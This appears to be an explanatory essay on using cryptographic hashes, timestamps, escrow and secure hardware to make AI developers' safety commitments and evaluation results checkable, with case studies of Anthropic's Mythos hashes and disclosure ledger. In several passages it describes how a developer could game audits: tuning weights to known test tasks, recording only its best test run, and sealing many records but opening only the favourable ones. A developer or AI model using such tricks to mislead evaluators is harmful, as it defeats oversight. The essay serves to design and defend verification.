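To check the record and confirm that the developer left certain data out, a verifier must see both the model and the training data. People who can only send questions to a model over the internet can't use the method, so for most leading models an auditor inside the company would have to do the checking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of 20 ways to monitor AI development through hardware. Liu and Sharma's result may justify a slightly better rating, but no developer should yet cite such a record as settled evidence in a safety case.

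### Fixing the weights before drawing the test

Whether the developer fixes the weights before the evaluator chooses the tasks can matter as much as the hashes. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) shows that a model can pass on test data its developer had already seen and fail on fresh data. The remedy is to fix the weights first and then draw test data that is independent of both the model and its training data.

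For the biological weapons test on model A, the developer would lodge d on 10 March. On 11 March, as before, a public random number would determine which 1,000 tasks to use from a pool of 5,000 that an outside evaluator had written and sealed. The developer couldn't adjust the weights to suit the tasks, because it would have lodged d before anyone knew which ones would be used. Before the tests began, the evaluator would recompute w from the files loaded on the test computer.

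If the developer then retrains the model, the new version needs a new manifest and a new draw of tasks. The retrained model may have learned from the first 1,000 tasks, so the evaluator should retire them. A pool of 5,000 tasks is enough for five tests. Evaluators who reuse a public set of tasks to save money lose most of the procedure's benefit.

Recent trials suggest a way to hide the tasks from the developer even while the test runs. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposed loading the model, the evaluator's program and the test data into secure hardware, running the test there and publishing the signed result in a public registry. In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google had put a commercial model through this kind of test, which hid the weights from the evaluators and the questions from Google.

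OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that the auditing non-profit AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They used unpublished questions from the industry group MLCommons and from the institute. OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote PySyft, had tried the method in 2024 with Anthropic and Britain's AI safety institute, but only with the small public model GPT-2 and public questions. Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller models, so testing it doesn't show that the method works for a model of several terabytes.

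### A hash in the model's name

*Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, by Audrey Tang (2026), Taiwan's first digital minister, combines several of these ideas into one proposal. Tang had been helping SpaceXAI publish the program that recommends posts on X. Releasing the running weights could have helped fraudsters, and would not have established which system the company had released. A name like "Model 4.5" may refer to different models at different times. Tang contrasts this with commercial operating systems, where a list of hashes for all the components lets everyone confirm that they have the same version.

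Under the proposal, the name of each deployed version would include a hash. The developer would run the tests for its published safety report inside secure hardware, which would record the complete transcripts and hashes of the inputs. It would then put the deployed model in escrow and commit to a schedule for revealing it, so that anyone could eventually check the hash and the transcripts.

The hash in the name is the easiest part to adopt, and it would help customers immediately. With the repeatable answers Tang wants from the service, a customer could send the same 100 questions every morning and would have good reason to complain if the answers changed but the name didn't. The hash should be d, because w would not change with a new system prompt.

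The identifier also has to be long enough. A company might prefer a short name such as "model-a-07c2e91b", which includes only eight characters of the hash. A dishonest developer could then prepare a second version and keep changing a comment in its settings file until the first eight characters matched. The settings are on the last line of the manifest, so each attempt takes little computation, and the search would take a little over an hour, like the search for eight lost characters of a blinding value. The short name is fine for conversation, but the service should return all 64 characters with every answer.

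The recorded test run would let outsiders check whether a company tested the same system it sells and published the complete transcript, which they currently can't do. The secure hardware would have to handle the largest models, though, and the transcript would cover only that run. A company could still test privately first and record the run it liked best, but drawing new tasks for the recorded run makes this less useful.

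The reveal schedule is harder to get right. Tang suggests revealing the weights once public models are already ahead on all the risks that the company tracks. For cyberattacks, this might not take long. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the best downloadable models trail the best private ones by four to seven months in cyber abilities. If that gap holds, public models could catch up by October with a model released in March. They could take longer to catch up on other risks, and Tang's condition requires them to be ahead on all of them.

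Someone other than the developer also has to decide when the condition is met, because a developer that wants to protect its trade secrets can always find a test on which its old model is still ahead. A fixed release date works best for documents but would be dangerous for weights, because public models might not have caught up by then. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) stresses that developers lose control of weights once they are public. People who download them can also strip out the safety training. The schedule should therefore fix the date on which an outside body decides whether to release the weights, and let that body postpone the release if the risk is still too high.

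Tang adds that zero-knowledge proofs could show, before the reveal, that the committed model produced particular outputs. This would be practical for a few disputed answers, even with the computation such proofs now require.

### Escrow of the weights, or only a hash

Under Tang's schedule, someone has to hold the weights until the reveal. An escrowed copy would also help an investigator if the company went bankrupt or deleted the model, since no one can tell from w alone how a lost model behaved. Storage is no obstacle, because 2 terabytes fit on a single drive that costs a few hundred dollars.

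Theft is the main objection to giving an outsider a copy of the weights. A thief with a connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy model A in about 27 minutes. The known leaks have come from outsiders trusted with a copy. In 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA weights with approved researchers, and within about a week anyone could download them online. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked an old Mistral model. The leaked copy was a lower-precision version, so its hash would not have matched the original's, and Mistral would have needed other evidence to recognise it.

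A company that gives a copy of its weights to an escrow agent creates a second place they can be stolen from. Suppose both places are well guarded and each has a 1 per cent chance of theft a year. Over five years, the risk of theft rises from 4.9 per cent with one copy to 9.6 per cent with two. An ordinary software escrow firm is likely to be much easier to steal from than a leading AI company, so the real increase would probably be larger.

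Encrypting the weights and splitting the key among several holders, as with a sealed threshold, reduces the danger but leaves two weak points. Someone still has to confirm that the encrypted file contains the weights behind w, either by watching the encryption or by having it run in secure hardware. The weights also have to exist in readable form somewhere when the holders open the deposit.

A recent standard might help with the opening, because an investigator could question the model without getting a copy. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes the Weight Custody Manifest from OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing. The weights stay encrypted until a server proves that it meets conditions signed by the model's builder, and only then does a separate service release the key. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an Nvidia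 H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers, but the public demonstration uses synthetic evidence rather than evidence from real chips. The standard is still a developer preview, and an attacker who extracted a key from a chip would pass its checks.

Alternatively, the holder can keep only hashes. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* sketches such a scheme for parties that distrust each other. The verifier receives signed hashes, the developer keeps the evidence, and the verifier can later demand that the developer load a random part of it into a secure environment for inspection. For model A, an auditor would visit the company, recompute w in a few minutes and ask the model some of the recorded test questions, without the weights ever leaving the building.

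This works only while the developer still has the weights. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. That is more than most users can expect from other developers, but the promise ends if the company closes, which is when an investigator might need an outside copy. A company could also lose or delete the files without telling anyone, and learn of an audit early enough to prepare a false explanation.

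The holder can check for this remotely. Besides the manifest, the developer builds a hash tree over the model in 1-kilobyte pieces, with 2 billion pieces and 31 levels, and lodges the root. Every few months the holder names 50 pieces at random, and the developer sends them back with their proofs, about 100 kilobytes in all. If a tenth of the model has gone missing, the chance that all 50 pieces survive is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent. Each check reveals 50 kilobytes of a 2-terabyte model, which is of no use to a competitor. The contract should also specify where the weights must be, so that the developer isn't allowed to answer from a copy it has sent abroad or to a friendly company.

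For the most capable models, hashes with regular checks are currently a better choice than encrypted escrow. Criminals or a hostile government could use stolen weights without safeguards, and nobody could undo that, whereas a missing model mostly harms an investigation. Escrow makes more sense when the developer may not survive, or when public models have caught up and a theft would do little extra harm. A developer in financial trouble should arrange the deposit early, because a liquidator may see the weights as the company's most valuable remaining asset.

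## Opening a commitment and judging the result

On day 90 the developer publishes its release rule for model A together with the blinding value r. Readers have to decide whether the developer sealed this rule on 1 March, whether it sealed any others, and whether it followed this one. They should work through six checks in order, because failing an early check can make the later ones pointless.

### The six checks

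| Check | What a failure means | Innocent cause to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Get the record and r from the developer, and c from the holder or an old copy | Nobody can test the record | Lost files, or a request that reached the wrong person |
| 2. Recompute the hash and compare it with c | This isn't the file the developer sealed | A program re-saved the file or changed its line endings |
| 3. Verify the timestamp token or log receipt | Nothing outside the company supports the date | The developer timestamped a signed copy of c and sent the wrong file |
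| 4. Confirm that the holder's key was valid on that date | Someone may have made the token later | The holder retired the key and gave no reason |
| 5. Look for other commitments by the same developer | The developer may have picked this record after seeing the result | An amendment, or an entry made to test the system |
| 6. Compare the record with what the developer did | The developer broke its rule | An exception in the record, or a word with two meanings |

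The reader should get c from a source other than the developer, because a company that supplies the record, r and c together could have made all three just before the opening, and they would still match.

If the hash doesn't match, the reader can try a few harmless variations before accusing the developer. The developer may have hashed r as raw bytes or as hexadecimal characters, with either kind of line ending, with or without a final line break, and with or without the hidden marker that some programs put at the start of a text file. These four choices give 16 combinations. A match on any of them is as convincing as a match on the first try, because the chance of an accidental match is 16 in 2^256. If none of them works, the developer hasn't opened its commitment and the reader can stop there.

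A bad timestamp token or a doubtful key puts only the date in question. The record still matches c, but the company may have committed to it after the test. A second token or a log entry can still establish the date, as can a renewal token if the only problem is that the first certificate has expired.

Searching one log for other commitments takes a minute, but the developer may have used several logs, so the reader should also ask it to state in writing that it sealed no other rule for this model and hazard. A false answer could violate California's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

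The last check takes judgement, even when nobody doubts the text or its date. Anthropic's safety policy promised a published discussion of the risks whenever the company publicly deployed a model much more capable than its earlier ones. In April 2026 it gave a limited group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* accused the company of breaking the promise, and people then argued about whether a limited release was a public deployment, which cryptography can't settle.

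### Anthropic's fifteen hashes

Anthropic has made the largest public set of sealed commitments by an AI developer. They concern software flaws that its models found. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published the first 15 on 7 April in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They couldn't describe the flaws because the makers of the software hadn't fixed them yet, and they acknowledged that this made their claims hard to verify. Instead, they listed SHA-3-224 hashes of seven written reports and eight proof-of-concept files, each of which demonstrates a flaw by exploiting it. They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the affected party.

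A copy of the post from 17 July still listed all 15 hashes and linked to none of the documents. There seems to be no public report of an opening since then, so nobody outside the company has been able to check whether any of the hashes match their documents.

That doesn't prove Anthropic is late. If it had reported all the flaws on 7 April, the deadline would have been 20 August, but it didn't publish the dates of its reports, so outsiders can't work out the deadline for any hash. A hash still unopened on 5 December is on time only if Anthropic reported the flaw on 23 July or later, at least three and a half months after announcing that it had found it. That could easily happen with one or two flaws, but it would be surprising for all fifteen.

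Anthropic's other statements make the deadline less clear. Garrity found in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the company's general disclosure policy allows a 14-day extension if the software's maker is making progress on a fix, and lets Anthropic adjust deadlines in extenuating circumstances. The April promise has no such exceptions. In May, Anthropic said the usual 90 days run from the discovery of a flaw, while the April post counted from the report. A calendar date next to each hash would have prevented this confusion.

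Anthropic has a decent reason to hesitate, because opening the hash of a proof-of-concept file requires publishing the file, which could help criminals attack anyone who hasn't installed the fix. Three of the files appear to have a matching report with its own hash, so Anthropic could publish those reports and keep the files sealed for longer. The other five have no report on the list.

Replacing each hash with a link also removes the value readers need for the comparison, so anyone who wants to check the documents should save the 15 hashes now. The company has already edited the post once, on 9 April, to update the list of authors, according to its note. That change is harmless, but readers need a copy from before the edit to confirm that the hashes stayed the same.

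A match would prove that Anthropic had the file by the date on which outsiders first saw the hash, but nothing about the contents. According to a footnote in the post, the files "could be empty". To learn whether a flaw was real, a reader has to ask the people who maintain the software or test the old version. The post also wrongly credits preimage resistance with preventing Anthropic from swapping a document. The relevant property is collision resistance, because Anthropic would write both documents. The conclusion still holds, since nobody can find SHA-3-224 collisions either.

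### The ledger that followed

In May, Anthropic opened a public dashboard with a much longer list, the disclosure ledger, for flaws in open-source software. On 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026), the ledger had 7,349 entries, each a SHA-3-512 hash.

Anthropic explains how to recompute a hash. The sealed document describes one finding in a fixed format, with the fields in alphabetical order and no extra spaces, so that everyone hashes the same bytes. It includes the project, the title, a description, the steps to reproduce the flaw, and severity ratings by Claude and by an outside security firm. For the proof-of-concept file, it includes only a hash, so Anthropic can open an entry without publishing the means of attack. This solves the problem with the April list.

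The format has no blinding value. The long descriptions should make most entries impossible to guess, but Anthropic may leave a field empty if it doesn't know or doesn't commit to the content. An entry with no description, no steps and no proof-of-concept hash would be much easier to guess. Adding a random 32-byte field to every document would prevent such guessing with no drawback.

Once the disclosure period for a finding ends, Anthropic publishes the document on its own page. If the outside firm has changed its severity rating since the document was sealed, the page shows both the sealed rating and the new one. Showing both is good practice for any commitment, because readers can see a change of mind without having to look for it.

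Anyone can recompute the hashes of the opened entries with a short script, but no one appears to have published the results. The most thorough outside review, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), compared dates and totals and did not mention recomputing hashes. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on security flaws, reported in September that the dashboard listed 421 flaws as patched while the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. Part of the gap may exist because a maker can patch a flaw before its entry opens, but Garrity also found that the lists of public vulnerability records didn't match.

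Anthropic promises never to remove a hash. It marks a withdrawn entry but keeps the hash and date, so the total can't shrink unnoticed. In September, Garrity counted 245 withdrawn entries out of 2,736, or 9 per cent. Anthropic says it may withdraw an entry because the finding was wrong, somebody already knew about the flaw, or staff edited the details, which produces a new hash and a new entry. If Anthropic withdrew an entry before opening it, readers see only the hash and date, so they can't tell a mistake from an edit. Anthropic could easily publish the reason, and could link an edited entry to its replacement.

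In a few cases Anthropic may clear a finding after opening it, and then it withholds the text and the sealed document. Only readers who had already saved the document can still check it.

The ledger doesn't open the April hashes either. It lists a flaw in a virtual machine program that seems to fit one of the descriptions in the April post, but the ledger's hash for that flaw covers a different document in a different format. Anthropic would still have to publish the original file to open the April hash.

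### What outside copies prove

Each ledger entry has a "Date committed". Anthropic now warns that this date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. The date is therefore no better as evidence than the one a developer types at the top of its threshold.

Earlier versions of the page made stronger claims. On 22 May, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the ledger made it possible to prove a finding's "existence and commitment date" without revealing its content. Anthropic's *Disclosure ledger* described the hash as "published immediately as proof of possession" once an outside firm had validated the finding. The new warning is more accurate, and outsiders can compare it with the old wording because other websites had copied the page.

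The date could matter if two people claim the same discovery. Garrity found that the ledger had received only two bulk updates by early September. If an entry dated 15 June first appeared in one of them, and the program's maintainers had fixed the flaw in July, only Anthropic's records would support its claim to have found the flaw first. Garrity did find overlaps, counting 18 published findings that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.

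The existing copies prove different things. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a public security mailing list on 23 May, Coopersmith (2026) recorded that the ledger had up to 1,611 entries and that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws. If a later version showed only 1,500 entries from before that date, the message would be evidence that some had disappeared. But the message doesn't contain the hashes, so it couldn't reveal that one entry had been replaced by another. A full copy of the list could, and it would also show that every hash on it existed by the day of the copy.

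Copies can also show a change of practice. In May, according to the dashboard, Anthropic had sent 1,129 findings straight to maintainers "at their request", without an outside review. In November the number was 3,225, the phrase "at their request" was gone, and the text suggested that requests were only one of the reasons. Carlini and colleagues had promised in April to announce any relaxation of human review in advance. A reader can check whether Anthropic kept that promise by looking for an announcement between May and November.

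The checksum that Anthropic publishes with each dated version of the page could make the volunteers' job much easier. It is a SHA-3-512 hash of the data behind the page. If that data includes the whole ledger, as it appears to, anyone who posts the 128-character hash to a dated mailing list timestamps all 7,349 entries at once. The data file also has to survive, or there is nothing to compare with the checksum.

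An independent timestamp would do the same without relying on a stranger to take an interest. One timestamp token a day, on the root of a tree of that day's new hashes, would be enough, though it couldn't verify the dates of earlier hashes.

### Sealing every outcome

Suppose a forecaster seals answers to ten yes-or-no questions about next year, such as whether a certain law will pass. In December the forecaster opens the record, and all ten answers are right. The hash matches and the timestamp is genuine.

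Ten yes/no questions have 2^10 = 1,024 possible sets of answers. A forecaster who seals every set is certain to have one that is entirely correct, and can open that one and never mention the other 1,023. Hashing the sets takes a fraction of a second, and with a hash tree a single timestamp token covers them all.

A perfect score is weaker evidence of skill when a forecaster has committed to more records. Someone tossing a coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten yes-or-no predictions right. A good forecaster who is right 80 per cent of the time has a chance of 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. With one record each, the good forecaster is about 110 times likelier to get a perfect score. If each commits to all 1,024 possible records, both are certain to have a perfect one, and the score is no evidence of skill.

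Sealing each answer separately takes even less work. The forecaster needs only 20 records, a yes and a no for each of the ten questions, and opens the ten that came true. Readers should therefore be more suspicious of ten separate openings than of one record with ten answers.

An anonymous Twitter account used the same trick on the 2014 football World Cup final. The day before the match, the account, which claimed to expose corruption in FIFA, football's governing body, predicted that Germany would win 1–0 in extra time, that there would be a goal in the second half of extra time, and that Mario Götze would score. All of this came true, and many people took the messages as proof that the match was fixed. The explanation that soon spread was that the account had posted many predictions and deleted the wrong ones.

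Twitter dated the messages, and the account couldn't change the dates. With one message for each of 20 plausible scores, three ways for the match to end, two halves of extra time and 46 players in the two squads, the account needed only 20 + 3 + 2 + 46 = 71 messages to cover every possibility. Predictions that combined all four details would have needed up to 20 × 3 × 2 × 46 = 5,520 messages.

The account had to delete its wrong guesses, which people could notice. A forecaster who uses sealed records doesn't need to delete the wrong ones, because they look like random characters until they are opened. If the forecaster used a hash tree, though, the proof for the opened record may give a clue to how many others exist. If that proof contains ten hashes, the tree may have as many as 1,024 places, and a reader should ask what is in the others.

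An AI developer can also choose which results to include before it seals anything. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained in April that Anthropic had shown the public only "a highlight reel" of its model's successes, with no rate of false alarms. The ledger only partly addresses this complaint. It covers findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and its 7,349 entries are fewer than a fifth of the 37,966 candidates the models had produced by November. Even if every entry were a real flaw, nobody could use the ledger to calculate how often the models are wrong. Anthropic does publish a figure, 94.2 per cent of the 6,376 findings that outside firms had reviewed, but readers have to take its word for the totals.

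### Making unopened records count

The best defence against selective opening is for the forecaster to announce in advance how many records there will be and that any left unopened will count as wrong. Someone who sealed both answers to each of ten yes/no questions and opened only the ten correct ones then scores ten out of 20. Someone who sealed all 1,024 possible sets of answers and opened the perfect one scores one out of 1,024. Both results are what guessing would produce on average.

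Each record's number has to appear openly in its log entry, like the version number of a safety case, so that readers would notice if two records had the same number. Before making the first record, the developer should also name the log, declare the total number of records, and state that records elsewhere don't count. Readers can then ignore anything outside the list and don't need to search other logs.

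A known company can't easily escape this rule, but an anonymous forecaster can. One person could open 1,024 accounts, declare that each has only one record, and later publicise only the account that got everything right. A perfect score from an account nobody had heard of before the results is therefore weak evidence, even if its record verifies.

The opening date also needs to be set in advance, for every record on the list at once. If the developer can choose the day later, it can open the successes immediately and delay the failures until few people are interested. A date that depends on another event, such as Anthropic's report to a software maker, works only if the developer publishes the date of that event.

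Finally, somebody else should be able to open the record if the developer doesn't. An escrow agent can do this on a fixed date, under a contract that leaves little room for a disputed release. Cryptography offers another way. Several independent organisations run a network called drand, which publishes a signed random value every few seconds. Free software can encrypt a file so that anyone can decrypt it once the value for a chosen future moment appears. The developer can publish the encrypted record on day 0, and from day 90 it can't stop anyone from reading the record.

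This method has two weaknesses. First, drand's operators can read the file early if enough of them conspire, and so can anyone who breaks the elliptic-curve mathematics the method relies on. Such a break has been a serious worry since the announcement of December 2026. Second, nobody can postpone the opening, even if publication has become dangerous. The method suits a release threshold, but using it would be reckless for a software flaw that may still be unpatched or for test tasks about biological weapons.

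### Who can demand an opening

After the promised date, anyone can ask a company to open its commitment, but only some people can force it to. A beneficiary of an escrow contract can enforce the contract's terms. An auditor can rely on an access agreement for as long as it lasts. Regulators have whatever powers the law gives them, and a court can order a company to produce its documents in a lawsuit.

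A sealed commitment makes such an order much more precise. Normally a court asks for "all documents concerning the release threshold", and the other side has to trust the company to hand over the right draft. With c in a public log, the court can ask for the file that produces c, and a clerk can check in a second that the file matches, because an edited version would not produce c.

On 10 August 2026 Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, led a demand for information from Anthropic about security incidents. The company replied on 24 August. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar listed questions it said Anthropic had "failed to fully answer". They included which models, tests and period Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs covered, and whether the company could now affirm that the three incidents it had found were the only ones. Unlike a congressional committee, a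 single member can't issue a subpoena, so Anthropic could choose how much to answer.

Opening one record would not answer the question about other incidents, because Casar needs to know that nothing is missing. If Anthropic had numbered its test runs and lodged a hash tree of the records every week, an auditor could at least have confirmed that the 141,006 runs were all the runs in the tree for that period.

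### When the developer refuses

A refusal to open a commitment doesn't show whether the developer broke its promise, lost the blinding value or honestly believes that publication would be dangerous. Courts are cautious about drawing conclusions from missing evidence. Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if a company loses electronic records that it should have kept for a lawsuit, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the company only after finding that it meant to deprive the other side of them. The developer should set a stricter rule in the public part of the log entry, that any failure to open counts as a breach. It could add a penalty, such as not offering the model to new customers until it opens the record.

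A developer with a safety reason to keep the record secret can still open it in confidence to an auditor, who can announce whether it matches c and whether the company kept to it. Software flaws allow a simpler check because the maintainers already have Anthropic's report. Anthropic could send them the exact sealed document and let them confirm the hash without telling anyone else about the flaw. In June, Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security) that the company withheld details and expected people to trust it. Confirmation from maintainers would have answered some of that complaint without helping attackers.

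How much a refusal should damage a developer depends on the other evidence. If Anthropic never opened the April hashes, readers should give it no credit for those 15 claims. But its general claim that its models find real flaws would still have support, because other organisations had issued 733 public identifiers for findings in the ledger by November. Model A's release rule has no such support. If the developer refuses to open it, outsiders know only that the company made some promise and then released the model, and they should treat the promise as broken. The next time the company seals a rule, outsiders should insist that it deposit the record on day 0 with a holder who will publish it without asking the company's permission.
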